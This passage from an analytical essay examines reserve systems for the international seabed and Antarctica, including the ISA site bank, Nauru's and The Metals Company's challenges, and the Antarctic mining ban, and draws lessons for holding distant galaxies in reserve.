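Governments later reversed 24% of the changes worldwide and 67% of those in the Amazonian countries. For example, President Trump cut the Bears Ears monument in Utah by 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Reversal works if the land is still intact, but in space it would work only until the probes left.

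### The second site on the seabed

The reserve system for the international seabed is more elaborate, with a holder and rules for sharing. The Law of the Sea Convention puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of minerals beyond national waters. International Seabed Authority (2024) sets out how part of the seabed goes into reserve. When a developed country applies to explore for nodules (lumps of metal ore on the sea floor), it must propose an area large enough for two mines, up to 150,000 square kilometres in all. It then divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value.

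Independent experts check the estimate and recommend which part the applicant should get. The other part goes into a "site bank" for developing countries or the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. The applicant has little reason to make one part better, since it might not get that part, much as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses.

This could help with a problem in the proposals for space, where someone has to decide which regions the first owners get. A country that wanted ten galaxies could survey twenty and sort them into two equal groups, and the holder would pick the group to reserve. But an applicant usually knows more about its sites than the holder does. The Authority found that some seabed samples were as much as 100 kilometres apart, too far to classify the deposits properly.

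Applicants have mostly avoided giving up territory when they had the choice. For two other types of ore, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority lets them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a second site. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust contractors chose to promise a stake.

By 2024, contractors sponsored by seven developing countries held 502,411 square kilometres of the reserve, or 36% of the area contributed for nodules, and the Enterprise held none. The seven countries included China, whose contractor took 72,745 square kilometres, partly from areas that another Chinese organisation had contributed. The Authority's brief gives two totals for the nodule area left that spring, 963,119 square kilometres in March and 839,218 in May, without explaining the difference, and a holder tracking millions of galaxies would need better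 records.

The rules also allowed foreign companies to take part. Nauru and Tonga sponsored two contractors that received reserved sites in 2011. According to GEO365, The Metals Company, a Canadian business, explored the Pacific seabed through its partnership with those two countries. The reserve restricted which governments could sponsor a miner but had much less effect on whose investors would profit.

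Nauru then used its position to hurry the Authority. In 2021 Nauru invoked a rule that, according to IISD, gives the Authority's council two years to finish its mining regulations once a state announces that it intends to apply. The council missed the deadline. More than 40 governments want a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that in July 2026 the council delayed the rules again but extended the disputed contract of the company that Nauru sponsors.

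That company and its Tongan counterpart had also taken the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases to reach the tribunal chamber for seabed disputes, and the first to test the legal limits of the Authority's discretion. *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026), from the Pacific news service PINA, reported the July ruling as a victory for the contractors, though the chamber had ordered only provisional measures. A holder that answers to a court is less likely to abuse its power, but those it restrains can also use the court to challenge it.

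The Metals Company has meanwhile sought to bypass the Authority by applying to the United States. The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 law allows its ocean agency, NOAA, to license seabed mining in international waters. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, NOAA has issued exploration licences under that law but never a permit for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to encourage the industry, and the company applied through an American subsidiary. A January 2026 rule lets applicants seek an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together.

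NOAA found The Metals Company's main application fully compliant in April 2026 and later certified a separate one for exploration. Two conservation groups sued over that certification on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on the main application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

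The International Seabed Authority (2025) maintains that any state or company that mines the international seabed outside its rules breaks international law. But it cannot withdraw an American permit. If NOAA grants one, the Authority's members will have to decide whether to punish the company, tolerate its mining or start mining themselves before others take the best sites.

The seabed case shows how a sponsor can open a reserve to outsiders and how a powerful non-member can offer them another route, but a single institution cannot show how often such reserves fail. The case also provides little evidence of whether the rules can withstand real demand, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Greenberg Traurig attributes the weak demand for American permits to missing technology, missing environmental data and poor economics. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards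 First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that in November 2026 a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the Authority has no role.

### Antarctica

Antarctica has the best record. Seven countries claim parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, countries keep their existing claims but may not enlarge them or make new ones. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

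Article IV made the treaty easy for claimants to sign, since each could tell its public that it had conceded nothing. It also removed most of the reward for arriving first, because a new base gives a country no title to territory. Countries still have some reason to build bases, since a state that joined later gets a vote only if it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. Voting countries may send inspectors to any base at any time, without the notice that the Moon Agreement requires.

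The original Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. In 1988, after years of negotiation, its members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members agreed on a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol came into force in 1998.

This ban has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. Until then, every country with a vote must agree to any change. From 2048, any of those countries can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban stays in place unless a binding set of mining rules replaces it. Three-quarters of the voting countries, including all 26 that had votes in 1991, would also have to ratify any change. If the conference adopted a change and it did not take effect within three years, any party could leave the protocol with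 two years' notice. The ban is thus the default, but a country has a slow way out if it first persuades most of the others to support a change.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the design and how much to the ice. Ice averaging about two kilometres thick covers some 98% of the continent, and no company has shown that it could mine there at a profit. Governments generally find it easier to protect land that few people want. *What is Threatening Forests in Protected Areas?* reports that 3% of protected forest disappeared between 2001 and 2012, compared with 5% of all forest. It also notes that protected areas tend to lie where farming would earn less. Part of their apparent success therefore comes from their location.

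The seas around Antarctica offer a rough comparison because they contain krill and fish, which people already know how to sell. Many of the same governments made a separate agreement in 1980 that allows fishing within limits. Some of them were already fishing there, whereas nobody was mining the continent when they banned mining. This suggests that the low value of mining there explains much of the ban's success, though not all of it. Countries with overlapping claims could still have fought over the continent for prestige or military advantage, as Britain and Argentina later fought over the Falkland Islands, and the freeze on claims gave them less reason to.

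The treaty has been in force for 65 years, which is too short a time to settle the matter even if its record were perfect. If the chance of collapse were the same each year, 65 years without a collapse would show only that this chance was unlikely to exceed about 4.6% a year. That limit is about 16 times the annual risk that would be acceptable over a century in the worked example.

### What carries over to space

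The value of what is held back probably matters most. In this respect, distant galaxies resemble Antarctic minerals, because no one can exploit them yet. Once someone can build self-replicating probes cheaply, they will resemble the Amazon, where one person with a chainsaw and a few cattle can take something worth selling. The Antarctic states agreed on their ban before anyone had a mine there, which supports negotiating over the galaxies while they are still out of reach, though the agreement might not survive once they can be exploited. Other countries could also use ports, customers or a home government to put pressure on a company that mined Antarctica, but they could not do this to someone who had permanently left for another galaxy.

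The Amazon's lesson about purpose applies more directly, because "unowned until a later decision" describes undesignated forest almost exactly, and that forest did worse than land with any other legal status. A treaty could avoid the worst of this by copying Article IV, so that no base, registration or probe in the reserve could ever support a claim. It would also have to rule out amnesties convincingly, because Brazil's land grabbers invest in the hope of one. But designated forest may owe its protection to the agency, staff and budget that designation often brings, rather than to the legal label. A reserve with the label but no staff might do no better than undesignated forest.

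Better monitoring would not be enough by itself. Satellites recorded the clearing of the Amazon every year, and whether clearing rose or fell depended largely on how the government responded to the images. A government that had ignored the images for years could still send police to the same place later, but the holder of a reserve in space that ignored a launch for a few decades might never catch up with it.

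Giving outsiders a stake in a reserve can work against it, as happened with the seabed. Nauru had a share in the reserved sites and used it to press for mining, since it would earn nothing until mining began. Countries promised a percentage of the galaxies could do the same, even though such promises make them less likely to seize the reserve. A ban on selling or pledging future shares would help only if it also covered sponsorship. Otherwise a poor country could keep its share in name while a company financed the launch, chose the galaxies and took most of the gain.
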